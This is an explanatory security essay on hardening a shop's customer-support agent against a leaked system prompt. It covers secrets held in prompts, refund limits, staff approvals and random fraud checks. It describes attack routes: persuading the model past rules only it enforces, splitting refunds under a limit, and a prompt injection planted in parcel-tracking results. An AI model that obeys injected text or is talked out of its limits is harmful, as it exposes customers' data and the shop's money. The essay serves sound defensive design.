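Suppose the shop's support agent has tools for reading customer records, tracking parcels and issuing refunds. Its system prompt contains the password for the customer database and a staff code that lets callers skip the identity check. It also contains instructions to refund no more than $100 and to discuss a record only with the customer it belongs to. Then someone posts the whole prompt and the tool list online.

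The password and the staff code were secure only while they stayed secret. Now anyone who can reach the database can log in, and anyone who types the code can pose as staff. The shop has to replace the password and stop accepting the code.

The refund limit and the rule about records were weak before the leak because only the model enforced them. A persuasive message from a customer might have led the model to break either one. The leak makes this easier by showing the attacker exactly which rules to overcome.

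The shop can rebuild the agent so that publishing the prompt does much less damage. In the new version, the customer logs in through the shop's ordinary account page, and the harness selects which customer's record the record tool fetches. The tool has no argument for a customer number, so the model can't request anyone else's record, whatever instructions it is given.

The refund tool checks that the order belongs to the customer and enforces the $100 limit in code. A limit on each refund is not enough, because someone who knows it could split a $450 order into five $90 refunds. OWASP recommends cumulative limits for this reason and suggests setting them per session, but the shop should also count refunds by order and customer, since anyone can start a new session.

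A staff member must approve anything above the limit. OWASP recommends giving each approval an expiry time and tying it to the exact action, so an agent can't use approval for a $120 refund to issue one for $400. It also warns against letting the agent add its own claims of urgency to the request. The staff member should see the details from the order system instead of relying on the agent's summary.

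| Protection | What happens once the prompt and tools are public |
| --- | --- |
| Database password in the prompt | Fails until the shop replaces it |
| Staff code that skips the identity check | Fails |
| Refund limit enforced by the model | Was already weak and is now easier to attack |
| Record access tied to the customer's login | Holds |
| Refund limits enforced in code | Hold, including against split refunds |
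| Staff approval tied to one refund | Holds if staff check the request properly |

An outsider could also try to hijack another customer's conversation by putting a prompt injection in the parcel carrier's tracking results. The attacker would know from the public tool list that the agent can read records and issue refunds. If refunds go only to the original payment method, the attacker can't collect the money. The tracking tool could still leak personal data if the model could put arbitrary text in the request to the carrier. The harness should therefore take the tracking number from the order record and send nothing else.

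None of this stops a customer from lying about a parcel that did arrive. If the shop pays claims below $30 without checking them, a dishonest customer who learns this will claim $29. Secrecy therefore has some value here, and moving the threshold from the prompt to the refund software keeps it from leaking with the prompt. But a patient customer could still find the threshold by noticing which claims the shop pays immediately.

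Random checks depend less on secrecy. If the shop investigates one in ten small claims at random, it can publish that rule without revealing which claims it will check. A customer who makes ten false claims has a 35% chance of avoiding every check, and one who makes thirty has a 4% chance. The random choice serves the same purpose as the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle, and the shop makes a new choice for every claim.
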